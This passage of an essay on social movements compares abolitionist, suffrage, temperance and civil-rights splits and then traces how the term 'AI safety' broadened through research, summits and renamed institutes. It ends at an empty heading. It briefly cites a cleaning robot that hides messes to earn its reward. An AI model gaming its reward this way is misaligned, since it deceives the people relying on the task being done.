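Birney's allies founded the Liberty Party in 1840 and ran him for president. He won about 7,000 votes that year and 62,000 in 1844. At its height, in 1846, the party held 31 of the 1,717 seats in the lower houses of the free states. It may also have hurt its own cause in 1844, when Birney took nearly 16,000 votes in New York and James Polk beat Henry Clay there by about 5,000. Polk became president, and he wanted to annex Texas, where slavery was legal. In 1848 most of the party joined the new Free Soil Party, which asked only that slavery not spread to new territory. The Republicans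 later adopted this weaker demand and won the presidency with it in 1860.

The two wings of the abolition movement seem to have gained more from working separately than they lost. The split left two national societies asking the same donors for money, but money would have been short anyway because the Tappans' firm had run into trouble in the financial panic of 1837. The split also let each wing do things the other would have obstructed. Abolitionist politicians could ask for votes without having to defend Garrison's view that the Constitution was a pact with slaveholders, and Kelley could go on lecturing and recruiting.

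That judgement can't be very firm, because slavery ended through a civil war that neither wing had planned. The wings also hardly worked together, and they denounced each other for years. The quarrel most clearly helped the second cause. In June 1840 an anti-slavery convention in London refused to seat the women among the American delegates, and their exclusion gave the campaign for women's suffrage much of its early energy.

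### Woman suffrage and the Fifteenth Amendment

By the end of the Civil War, campaigners for women's votes were now the ones being told that their cause should wait. In 1865 the abolitionist Wendell Phillips argued for "one question at a time" and said that the hour belonged to Black Americans. Women's rights leaders proposed a merger with the Anti-Slavery Society, which declined, and in 1866 they founded the American Equal Rights Association to seek the vote for everyone, regardless of race or sex.

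In 1867 Kansas held separate referendums on votes for Black men and votes for women, and both failed. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony accepted help from George Francis Train, a wealthy Democrat who openly disparaged Black people. The American Equal Rights Association broke apart in May 1869 over the Fifteenth Amendment, which would bar states from denying the vote on grounds of race but not sex. Frederick Douglass, who had long supported votes for women, argued that Black men needed the vote more urgently because mobs were killing Black people for their race. Stanton and Anthony opposed the amendment because it left women out, while Lucy Stone, who also wanted votes for women, accepted it as progress.

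Stanton and Anthony formed the National Woman Suffrage Association, which worked mainly for a federal amendment and also took up issues such as divorce. Stone's American Woman Suffrage Association campaigned only for the vote, mostly in state legislatures. The states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment in 1870 without Stanton's support.

So the two groups split partly over an ally's cause, which is different from splitting over whether to take on a second cause. Stanton could have stayed out of the debate over the Fifteenth Amendment and kept asking for women's votes. By opposing it, she made supporters choose between the two causes and lost people who had supported both.

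The two associations merged in 1890, and the National American Woman Suffrage Association grew from about 7,000 members to two million. Success still came slowly, which suggests that division had not been the main obstacle. Colorado, Utah and Idaho gave women the vote by 1896, but no other state followed until Washington in 1910. By the time the Nineteenth Amendment became law in 1920, the movement had split again. Alice Paul's more militant group had left and picketed the White House, while the larger association lobbied the administration. The First World War, women's work during it and the growing number of states where women already voted all helped, and could explain the timing better than the movement's unity does.

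The united association's narrow focus also had drawbacks. In 1896 it voted 53 to 41 to dissociate itself from *The Woman's Bible*, in which Stanton, the association's first president, criticised scripture. Its leaders also distanced themselves from Black suffragists to reassure white Southerners. A single-issue organisation still has to decide which supporters' objections matter, and this one often sided against those with the least power.

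### "Do Everything" and the Anti-Saloon League

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union began in 1874 as a campaign against alcohol. Frances Willard, its president from 1879 until she died in 1898, gave it the slogan "Do Everything". The union came to support women's suffrage, prison reform, nurseries and a higher age of consent. By 1896, 25 of its 39 departments worked on something other than temperance.

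The union's first president, Annie Wittenmyer, had opposed taking up suffrage. The union caused a more damaging quarrel in 1884 by backing the Prohibition Party, which never won much more than 2% of the vote in a presidential election. J. Ellen Foster, an Iowa lawyer and a Republican, led a group out in 1889 and founded a nonpartisan temperance union. Many members could tolerate work on nurseries and prison reform, but Foster would not accept an alliance with one party.

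The union grew despite its wide programme, from about 138,000 members in 1891 to about 345,000 in 1921. In 1891 it was roughly twenty times the size of the new suffrage association. It also persuaded every state to require lessons about the dangers of alcohol in schools, which taught a generation of future voters. The union gave suffragists a large ally, but the connection also turned brewers against them, because brewers came to fear women's votes. Abigail Scott Duniway, who led the suffrage campaign in Oregon, blamed the connection with temperance for defeats there.

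The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, campaigned only against alcohol. It drew money and votes from Protestant churches and supported any candidate of either party who would vote its way, even one who drank. In 1905 it helped defeat Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, in a state that usually voted Republican. The League soon overshadowed the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Prohibition Party. It led the campaign for the Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1919.

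This is probably the best historical case for a single demand, since both organisations wanted the same law and the narrow one did more to get it through Congress. But the League also had advantages unrelated to its focus. Its members were mostly men, who could vote. The federal income tax, which the Sixteenth Amendment allowed from 1913, made the government less dependent on taxing alcohol. The war made it easy to attack brewers, many of whom were German American, and to argue that grain should feed soldiers. The League could also build on decades of work by the union, including those school lessons. In December 1913 members of both organisations marched to the Capitol together to ask for the prohibition amendment.

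Prohibition lasted less than fourteen years. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in December 1933, after widespread smuggling, years of gang violence and a depression that made alcohol taxes attractive again. The League's method had worked better for getting politicians to vote for a law than for getting people to obey it. A wider programme might not have helped, though. The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, which Pauline Sabin founded in 1929, beat the League with a version of its own single-issue strategy, uniting Republicans and Democrats behind repeal alone.

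### King and the Vietnam War

On 4 April 1967 Martin Luther King spoke against the Vietnam War at Riverside Church in New York. He had criticised the war in 1965, then said less about it after allies objected. At Riverside he argued that the war was taking money from anti-poverty programmes and killing a disproportionate number of Black soldiers. He also said he couldn't ask angry young men in American cities to renounce violence while he ignored the violence of their own government.

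Six days later the board of the NAACP, the country's oldest large civil rights organisation, called any attempt to merge the civil rights and peace movements "a serious tactical mistake". It thought a merger would serve neither cause. The board had reason to be cautious. President Johnson had signed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, and the NAACP's executive director, Roy Wilkins, still needed his help. Black Americans were also divided over the war. The Washington Post and the New York Times criticised the speech, as did Ralph Bunche, the Black diplomat who had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1950.

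King answered that he had never proposed a merger, and asked the NAACP to say whether it thought the war was right or wrong. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since the board was rejecting a joint campaign and King was defending his own freedom to speak. But he was by far the most famous person in the movement, so many people would have seen little difference between a joint campaign and King speaking for himself.

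King's argument about money made opposing the war essential to the campaign against poverty, but his argument about violence did not. He would have kept opposing the war even if it had taken no money from anti-poverty programmes, so for him opposing it was a second cause, held on moral grounds.

The immediate reaction to the speech was bad. In a Harris poll that May, nearly three quarters of Americans disagreed with King about the war, and most expected his position to hurt the civil rights movement. Johnson wanted little further contact with him. However, Gallup's ratings show that King had lost much of his popularity before the speech.

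| Year | Favourable view of King | Unfavourable view of King |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 41% | 37% |
| 1964 | 43% | 39% |
| 1965 | 45% | 45% |
| 1966 | 32% | 63% |

Riots in several cities, white resistance to King's campaign for open housing in Chicago, and the rise of Black Power probably explain much of the decline in 1966. They also make it hard to tell how much more harm the speech did.

Legislation is a better test of the speech's effect than popularity. A bill against housing discrimination failed in the Senate in 1966, before the speech. The Senate passed one in March 1968, eleven months after the speech and a few weeks before King's murder, and Johnson signed it that April. Clarence Mitchell, the NAACP's lobbyist in Washington, worked hard for the bill. King's opposition to the war didn't make civil rights laws impossible, perhaps because the NAACP had stayed out of the debate over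 it and could still talk to the president.

Public opinion also moved towards King. In the spring of 1967 only 37% of Americans told Gallup that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, but by August 1968 a majority did. A second cause can be unpopular when someone takes it up and respectable a year later. King could not have known that opinion would shift, and he died before he could benefit from it.

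### Gamson's 53 groups

Four famous cases can't show how often second causes help or hurt. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson tried to find out what successful movements had in common. According to Fuller, he drew 53 organisations at random from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and 49% of them succeeded, meaning they obtained most or all of the benefits they sought.

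Gamson judged a group's success by whether it won new advantages for the people it represented and whether its opponents accepted it as a legitimate spokesman for those people. He called the outcome a full response if the group got both, collapse if it got neither, pre-emption if it got only the advantages, and co-optation if it got only acceptance.

*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reports that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Successful groups also tended to be centralised and bureaucratic, and to avoid splitting into factions. The finding rests on only 53 groups, though it appears to support staying narrow strongly and researchers who study the subject still cite it. If half the groups had a single demand, a difference in success rates of less than about 27 percentage points between the two halves could easily be chance.

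Gamson also compared his groups on one characteristic at a time. A group that asks for one thing usually asks for less than a group that asks for five, so it may succeed because its demand is small rather than because it is focused. Critics pointed out that a large proportion of the sample were trade unions. A union that wants recognition from one employer has a far easier task than a movement that wants to rewrite the constitution.

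Other researchers have used Gamson's data, which he published in full, to separate these effects. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, found that groups that tried to replace or destroy an established group usually failed, and that groups with many strong alliances tended to do better than those fighting alone. According to Giugni, they found that not trying to displace an opponent mattered most, followed by the number of alliances, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions against opponents. Narrow goals helped, but less than allies did, and a group can have both.

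Jack Goldstone disputed nearly all of this in 1980. He reclassified some of Gamson's groups, dropped others and used a statistical model of when each group won. He found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether or when it succeeded, and that groups won during national crises, such as wars and depressions. If he was right, a movement's focus matters much less than whether it still exists and has a demand ready when a crisis comes.

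The historical cases partly support Goldstone. Slavery ended in the Civil War, and Congress approved national Prohibition and women's suffrage during or just after the First World War. But movements gained nothing in some other crises, and a movement could benefit from a crisis only if people had already built it.

The dispute became mostly an argument about methods, and later work did not settle it entirely in favour of either man. Frey and colleagues (1992) analysed Gamson's original sample, a version that took account of Goldstone's changes and a third version of their own. In Giugni's summary of their results, displacement goals and factionalism still affected whether groups won new advantages. The finding about factions has therefore held up better than the finding about single demands, which he does not mention there.

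If a second cause harms a movement, it may do so mainly by splitting it. Whether the movement splits depends on how it makes decisions as well as on the cause. Kretschmer notes that Gamson found centralised groups best able to prevent splits and groups with flat structures far more vulnerable. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics named infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. Many of them have presumably read Gamson, so their opinion is not fully independent of his findings.

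### Which organisations last

Later studies have often measured survival, which is easier to observe than success. They disagree about whether specialising helps.

King and Soule (2008), in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, measured how specialised organisations in the peace, women's and environmental movements were in their goals and tactics. According to a reader's summary on AcaWiki, the data came from protests reported in the New York Times between 1960 and 1986 and covered only groups active in New York State. Competition between organisations made them specialise more, but the more specialised groups were less likely to survive.

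The exception was movements in which a few organisations did most of the protesting, where specialising did not reduce a group's chances. King and Soule measured this concentration by squaring each organisation's share of activity and adding the results. Ten equal groups would score 0.10, whereas one group with 70% of the activity and three with 10% each would score 0.52. The theory behind the study comes from research on businesses such as breweries. When a few large brewers make beer for the mass market, they leave unusual tastes unserved, and small brewers can survive by serving those customers.

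Olzak and Johnson (2018) found the opposite in *The Risk of Occupying a Broad Niche for Environmental Social Movement Organizations*. They followed environmental organisations over time and found that those working on several distantly related issues were significantly more likely to disband than more specialised ones. They argue that a group with a distinct subject conveys its purpose more clearly. Larger organisations also lasted longer and young ones disbanded more often, much as with companies.

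Both studies could be right. King and Soule's sample includes only groups that appeared at protests reported in a newspaper, so it would miss a small society that spent thirty years testing river water. The environmental movement could also be concentrated enough for specialists to do well in it. Olzak and Johnson also looked at issues that were far apart. An environmental group that adds air pollution to its work on rivers widens its agenda much less than one that adds policing, as the Sierra Club did.

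Neither study provides much evidence about whether a movement achieves its goals, which can't be judged by whether its organizations survive. The American Anti-Slavery Society dissolved in 1870 because it had won, while the Woman's Christian Temperance Union still exists more than ninety years after national Prohibition ended.

### Activists with more than one movement

People can also connect movements by belonging to several. *Hybrid activism* (Heaney and Rojas, 2014) examines the American movement against the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of its organisations focused only on peace. Others, such as veterans' or feminist groups that opposed the wars, had hybrid identities that linked them to another movement as well.

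People who had been active in other movements were more likely than others to join hybrid organisations. These organisations were also more central in the network of contacts between antiwar groups and recruited more people to demonstrations. This supports the idea of borrowing a constituency. For example, a feminist who would never join a peace society may march with feminists who oppose a war.

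But marchers drawn from other groups may leave before the movement reaches its goal. In other work on the same movement, Heaney and Rojas found that Democrats largely stopped attending antiwar protests after Barack Obama's election, although the wars continued. High turnout also does not guarantee a change in policy, since large marches in early 2003 did not prevent the invasion of Iraq.

Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, studied variety across the whole civil rights movement. They used records of 292 national Black organisations active between 1955 and 1988, which listed 23 goals and 51 kinds of activity. For each year they calculated the chance that two organisations picked at random had different goals. That chance would be zero if every organisation worked on voting rights, 50% if half worked on voting rights and half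 on jobs, and 75% if four goals were equally common.

Olzak and Ryo found that more variety in goals led to more protests, while more variety in tactics made the movement more likely to get the policies it wanted. They had expected variety in goals to help with policy too, apart from its effect on protest, but the policy benefit they report comes from tactics. So a movement might draw more people by offering them several causes, and win more laws by having some members sue while others lobby or march.

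Cause and effect could run both ways. Olzak and Ryo also found that goals and tactics became more varied when the movement had more money and staged more protests, so some of the variety was a result of strength. They tried to allow for this statistically, but no experiment can settle the question.

This measure doesn't count how many goals each organisation has. A movement made entirely of single-issue groups can score close to the maximum if each group picks a different issue. So evidence that a varied movement does better is compatible with advice to keep every organisation narrow.

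### Fragmentation and division of labour

A movement with many specialised groups may be fragmented or may have divided its work sensibly, depending on whether each group's work helps or hinders the others'. If a lobbyist gets more meetings because protesters have frightened the government, they are dividing labour even if they dislike each other. The movement has fragmented if the lobbyist has to spend those meetings apologising for the protesters.

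*The Structure of Social Movements* (Gerlach, 2001) describes many American movements as "segmented, polycentric, integrated networks". They consist of many groups, with several competing leaders and no headquarters. The groups stay connected because people belong to more than one, read the same publications and attend the same events. Without those connections, a movement would have the disadvantages of a split without the benefits of specialising.

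Groups can have this kind of unity without merging. *Niche Activism* (Levitsky 2007) studied gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender organisations in Chicago, where activists saw groups as specialists that relied on one another. A legal group didn't have to organise street protests, because other groups did. This arrangement requires each group to believe the others' work is useful, and the Tappans and Garrison plainly did not believe that about each other's work.

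*Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) treats infighting as something that may or may not lead to factions and departures. One of its examples is the National Organization for Women, which decided in 1967 to support the Equal Rights Amendment. The amendment would have ended labour laws that protected women, which trade unions wanted to keep. Many members from those unions left, and one participant wondered whether the organisation would have any members remaining.

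The conference also endorsed abortion rights, and some members who thought this would put people off formed the Women's Equity Action League in 1968. The League avoided abortion and concentrated on jobs and education, filing complaints against hundreds of universities for discriminating against women. The United Auto Workers, whose members had been among those unhappy about the amendment, came to support it in 1970. Within a few years, the departures looked much more like a division of labour than the fragmentation they had seemed to be in 1967.

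King and the NAACP are a similar example, with less goodwill. Wilkins disapproved of what King was doing, but their organisations could still reach different people. This would have worked less well if the NAACP's board had joined King, and probably also if it had spent the next year attacking him.

### The cases that history leaves out

All four stories are famous partly because they contain a quarrel. Anyone looking for movements that took on a second cause will find the ones that split, because those left angry letters, minutes of crowded meetings and two rival histories. An organisation that added a second aim without much fuss leaves a line in an annual report. Even within the temperance union, the fight over the Prohibition Party is easier to find than the campaign to raise the age of consent, even though many states raised it.

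Researchers call a related mistake selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. *Movement Emergence and Success* notes that scholars who rely on single studies of major movements have long been criticised for it. If every case is a movement that grew large, nobody can tell what distinguishes those movements from ones that never got started. One remedy is to begin with communities that had a reason to protest and see which of them did. None of the studies here did the equivalent for second causes, which would be to list organisations that considered adding an aim, including those that decided against it, and follow them all.

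Gamson's random sample avoids the worst of this, but his work and the studies of survival share another problem. An organisation may widen its aims because it is already failing. Suppose that 50 of 100 organisations are in trouble, and that 80% of the troubled ones and 20% of the healthy ones will collapse whatever they do. Suppose 30 of the troubled ones take on a second cause, hoping to find new members, and 10 of the healthy ones do too. Of the 40 that widened their aims, 26 will collapse, or 65%. Of the 60 that didn't, 24 will, or 40%. The second cause did no harm in this example, but a researcher who compared the two groups would find a large difference.

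There is some evidence that movements that widen their claims already differ from those that don't. Contexts' *Building Broader Social Movements* describes research by Wang and colleagues, who tracked movement organisations from year to year and found that focused and cohesive movements were less likely to diversify. Since less focused movements were more likely to add claims, comparing them later with focused ones would exaggerate the effect of adding claims. Wang and colleagues still think movements risk their legitimacy when they make claims outside their existing focus.

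The bias can also run the other way, because some organisations widen after they have succeeded, when they still have staff and donors but no remaining purpose. The American charity now known as the March of Dimes raised money to fight polio, and turned to birth defects in 1958, three years after a vaccine arrived. Such organisations would make second causes look safer than they are. Factions raise the same difficulty. Gamson's divided groups may have split because they were failing, since people who are losing have more to quarrel about.

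### What would carry over to AI safety

AI safety is more like the movements that split than like the Anti-Saloon League, because it has many organisations and nobody who can settle disputes between them. It therefore can't stop every organisation from taking up a second cause, but organisations can choose different causes and work together without requiring support for any of them. An organisation trying to pass a bill has good reason to copy the League's single demand and its willingness to work with either party. It can leave other causes to groups that reach other people, as the NAACP and King did. The comparison is weakest on time, because these movements had decades to recover. The suffrage associations took 21 years to reunite and another 30 to win the Nineteenth Amendment. If AI safety has only a few years, it may never recover from a bad split, and it may get only one crisis in which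 to use the allies and proposals it has ready.

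## How "AI safety" came to cover more subjects

People could tell from the Anti-Saloon League's name what it wanted. "AI safety" can refer to work on human extinction, racist hiring programs or self-driving cars that hit cyclists. A field with such a broad name can take on more subjects without any of its members deciding to campaign on them, because other people may start using the name for their own work.

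### From cleaning robots to chatbots

People who feared that AI might cause human extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. According to *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, they wanted to make their concern respectable by broadening it to include ordinary engineering. The post's main example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that discusses how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase or covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. A robot that hides messes to earn its reward is a simple case of an AI pursuing the wrong goal, so engineers could work on the problem without holding any view about extinction.

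The plan partly succeeded, but some of the same community later regretted it and popularised the term "existential safety" to separate their concern from everything else "AI safety" now covered. At the British institute, the post's author worked alongside another research director, Yarin Gal, who called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

The meaning of "AI safety" widened further once companies began selling chatbots. Reducing racial and gender bias was a major goal of their early safety work, and internet companies already called their content moderators "trust and safety" teams. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it depicted Nazi soldiers as racially diverse. Many conservatives saw this as proof that AI companies were building left-wing politics into their products.

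"Alignment" was supposed to be more precise than "AI safety", but its meaning drifted too. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* explains that the word once referred to the problem of what an AI system wants. Researchers then began using it for getting chatbots to do what people ask, which also depends on whether the chatbots know how. One researcher recently told the post's author that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

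### "Notkilleveryoneism"

Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that small modern problems, which obviously wouldn't kill everyone, derailed work on the one that might. He pushed for a replacement name that nobody could apply to a content filter, "AI notkilleveryoneism". In March 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, published a post about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" (MIRI, 2023). The older term in brackets suggests that readers still needed it. The new name never spread far, perhaps because it sounds like a joke and no government would use it officially.

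Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, disputed the history behind the complaint, saying that "alignment" had never meant only that AI doesn't kill everyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used "value alignment" for giving AI goals that match human values, and MIRI's early definition required a system to pursue beneficial goals reliably. Both definitions are broader than avoiding extinction. Christiano blamed the community for defining its terms badly, rather than outsiders for changing their meaning. He suggested using "AI safety" for reducing any harm from AI and "AI existential safety" for preventing existential catastrophes.

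The history of "safety" supports Yudkowsky even less, since people who feared extinction chose the word partly because it was broad. But his complaint can still be about where the money goes, whatever the word meant in 2015. If a donor gives $10 million to "AI safety" and $8 million of it pays for filters against rude chatbots, $2 million is left for preventing extinction.

### What researchers publish as safety

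*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. That year they outnumbered ethics papers, whose share had stayed between 5% and 7%.

Very few of the safety papers were directly about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 published over the six years, 72% dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Another 28 papers, or 1.3%, covered control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This count probably understates the interest in catastrophe. A researcher may study interpretability out of fear of extinction without saying so in the abstract, and safety researchers publish much of their newest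 work as preprints and blog posts.

"Safety" doesn't seem to have come to mean mainly bias either, at least at these conferences. The classification mostly counted bias as ethics by definition, so the totals can't settle this, but the study also checked the vocabulary of each abstract. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms. Among researchers, then, "AI safety" has widened mostly to include the engineering of chatbots, roughly as the people who broadened the phrase intended. Companies and governments may use it differently.

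Silva draws the opposite lesson, that safety is too narrow. Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race. AI companies' published safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only Nvidia's and Cohere's have anything comparable for discrimination. Silva argues that anti-Black racism, which justified slavery and colonialism, has been catastrophic by any reasonable standard, and that a field that reserves "catastrophe" for harm to everyone at once has already decided whose suffering counts.

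One can agree about slavery and still think that a biased hiring program and an uncontrollable superintelligence need different experts. About 10% of ethics papers studied people directly, compared with 1% of safety papers, and a future disaster has no victims to study yet. But the case for separate experts doesn't cover harm caused by safety work itself. Several papers in the sample found that filters for toxic language penalised speakers of African American English. Researchers published these findings as ethics, but engineers who build such filters for safety ought to know about them.

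### How broad the field should be

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh make a more general case for breadth in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which contains the review of 383 papers mentioned earlier. They argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who come to it for other reasons and misleads the public about what the field does. Equating the two may also make people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures they would otherwise accept.

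*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) treats work on bias, misinformation and privacy as continuous with the field's traditional subjects. It argues that people should judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, without first asking whether it counts as safety. That is fair, but it doesn't settle what anybody should work on. Somebody who thinks extinction is likely and preventable will still make preventing it their first priority. A broader definition mainly affects who can apply for a grant or attend a conference.

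A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged from the other field. Of the rest, 72 only placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 connected them substantially, and 32 attacked the other field's whole approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to make such an attack.

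The 95.4% figure overstates the disengagement between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their measure counts any paper that doesn't discuss the other field, even a study of noisy images. A language model scored the papers, and at first its scores matched the researchers' only moderately. Agreement improved after the researchers reread the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

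The study is more useful on where AI safety and AI ethics overlap. Researchers in both fields want to understand how models reach decisions, and worry about bad benchmarks and weak governance. The overlap is most direct on values, where safety researchers build methods for training a model on human preferences and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. None of the 59 papers that connected the fields dealt with defending models against attacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on shared problems without insisting that the communities merge, since a forced merger could dilute both. An organisation could accept these findings and the recommendation while still campaigning only on extinction.

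Critics of the field describe the same competition from the other side. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that superintelligence has come to rank above democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. It cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused safety research. That funding at least shows that a determined funder can still support alignment research specifically, even though "safety" now covers more subjects.

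### Why a vague word attracts allies

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, calls an alliance conflationary if it is held together by a word that its members understand differently. *Conflationary Alliances* introduces the idea, using "justice" as an example, and suggests that "safety" may work the same way.

Such an alliance begins with several small groups that have different worries but all call what they want "safety". Nobody is against safety, so they join forces and become large enough to get something done. Then they have to decide what to do. Defining the word precisely shows some members that the alliance isn't working for them, so the others have a reason to avoid defining it. Critch describes a continual tension between clarifying the concept and keeping the alliance together.

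Suppose a parliament with 100 members votes on whether to create an AI safety institute. Twenty members want to prevent extinction, 20 want to prevent discrimination and 15 want to stop companies from selling faulty products. All 55 vote in favour, and the bill passes. The bill might have received only 20 votes if it had defined safety as preventing extinction. But the institute has one budget, and when its director spends most of it on preventing extinction, the other 35 supporters feel cheated.

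The vague word can also put people off. Suppose 40 of the members who voted against the institute would gladly fund tests of whether AI can help build biological weapons, but think "safety" means policing what people say about race. A bill limited to weapons and loss of control could then have passed with 60 votes, five more than the vague bill got.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Washington resembles this second case. He believes AI ethics has prejudiced policymakers against existential risk arguments, so much that the Trump administration and many people in Congress can't stand the word "safety". He says these people are very willing to discuss existential risk once someone can explain it to them. This is one observer's impression, and people who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open-minded than the rest.

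*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* agrees that people in Washington have confused safety with "wokeness", but puts more blame on the administration and technology interests, which used the confusion to dismiss worries about both unemployment and extinction. It also doubts the damage has been great. If opponents did this deliberately, a narrower name would have helped less than Mowshowitz suggests, because they could have attacked that name too.

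Critch's practice suggests a way to reduce the tension. He tries to rely on a vague word only where he is willing to say openly that people mean different things by it and that all the meanings deserve to be taken seriously. This openness makes allies less likely to be surprised later that they disagree about extinction.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Four international summits show what happened to "safety" once governments took it up.

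| Summit | Main subjects | Catastrophic risk in the joint statements |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable AI models | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Named help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Praised the earlier summits' work on safety but named no catastrophic risk |
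| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven themes, including skills, science, access to computing power, and safe and trusted AI | Called in general terms for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI |

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, already listed fairness, bias and privacy among the issues governments needed to address. The Seoul summit had a broader agenda but produced more specific promises about catastrophe. Sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. So adding subjects did not immediately weaken the work on catastrophic risk.

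The real break came in Paris, where the French called their meeting the AI Action Summit. The one specific risk they promised in their statement to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity". The hosts' interests explain the change at least as well as dilution does. France has its own leading AI company, Mistral, and President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment. The French had also chosen their themes during 2024, before Trump returned to office. India, the next host, wanted poorer countries to get more of the computing power and the benefits. It had no objection to the word "safety", since it announced its own AI Safety Institute in January 2025, a year before it hosted the AI Impact Summit.

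The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned against excessive regulation, suggested that large companies were asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias. The British government said the statement didn't do enough to address the harder questions about national security. Britain therefore wanted more attention to severe risks, while Vance wanted less talk of safety in general. A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and undemanding.

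### The renamed institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said in a press release that the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change.

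This was mostly good news for people worried about extinction. Later that year the institute backed the Alignment Project, which AlgorithmWatch notes is based on the view that today's methods of controlling AI probably won't be adequate for future systems. However, the government also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The renamed institute had dropped one set of present harms but taken on another, so its work still wasn't limited to catastrophic risks.

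In the United States the change was more hostile. In March 2025 Wired reported that the American institute had sent its research partners new instructions, dropping "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asking them to reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that national security had been used to justify censorship. The center's new remit covered "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies.

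The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, directed officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. It also recommended testing the most powerful models for threats to national security and funding research on interpretability and control.

This fits Mowshowitz's account quite well, because the government dropped the word "safety" and the work on bias but kept much of the work on catastrophe. The account fits loss of control less well. The new centre left it out of its list of examples, and "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for a danger that nobody can demonstrate until it is too late.

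### Telling the explanations apart

The American changes may only show that a new president disliked what the last one had built. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, and might have renamed the institute even if it had been called something else. A change of government doesn't explain the British renaming, since Labour had already been in power for seven months and had kept the old name. A wish to please Washington would explain the timing better, though the British government had its own reasons to emphasise security.

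Industry pressure explains Vance's attack on regulation better than it explains what happened to the institutes. In October 2024 more than 60 organisations, including large AI companies, asked Congress to make the American institute permanent. Companies that wanted to weaken it would presumably have tried to end its tests of their models, but the renamed centre kept its voluntary testing agreements.

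Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore kept the word "safety" in their institutes' names, which suggests that the problem was centred on Washington rather than a worldwide reaction to the word's broader meaning. Budgets and staffing would be better evidence than names. If the governments that dropped the word only wanted to avoid an association with work on bias, the share of each institute's staff who work on catastrophic risks should have held steady or risen.

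An experiment with congressional staff could test Mowshowitz's claim. Researchers would describe the same testing programme to everyone, but call it "AI safety" for half and "AI security" for the other half. Some people in each half would also read that the programme does no work on bias. If he is right, Republican staff should like the programme less when it is called "safety", and most of that difference should disappear among those told that it does no work on bias. If Republican staff mainly object to regulation, neither the name nor the statement about bias would change their views much, but making the tests voluntary would. If they are rejecting Biden's legacy, telling them who started the programme should have the largest effect.

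Until somebody runs that test, a campaigner who briefs Republicans can avoid much of the problem by leaving out the term "AI safety" and describing the danger itself, such as an AI system that its developers can't shut down.

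## Alliances with people who have other worries about AI

Describing the danger plainly may make people more willing to listen to a campaigner, but it doesn't win votes. Transformer reported that existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic. Far more people worry about jobs, children or surveillance, and many of them also want governments to restrain the companies that build AI. They could give the AI safety field the supporters it lacks, provided the field can work with them without giving up its own aim.

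### Why the worries might support one another

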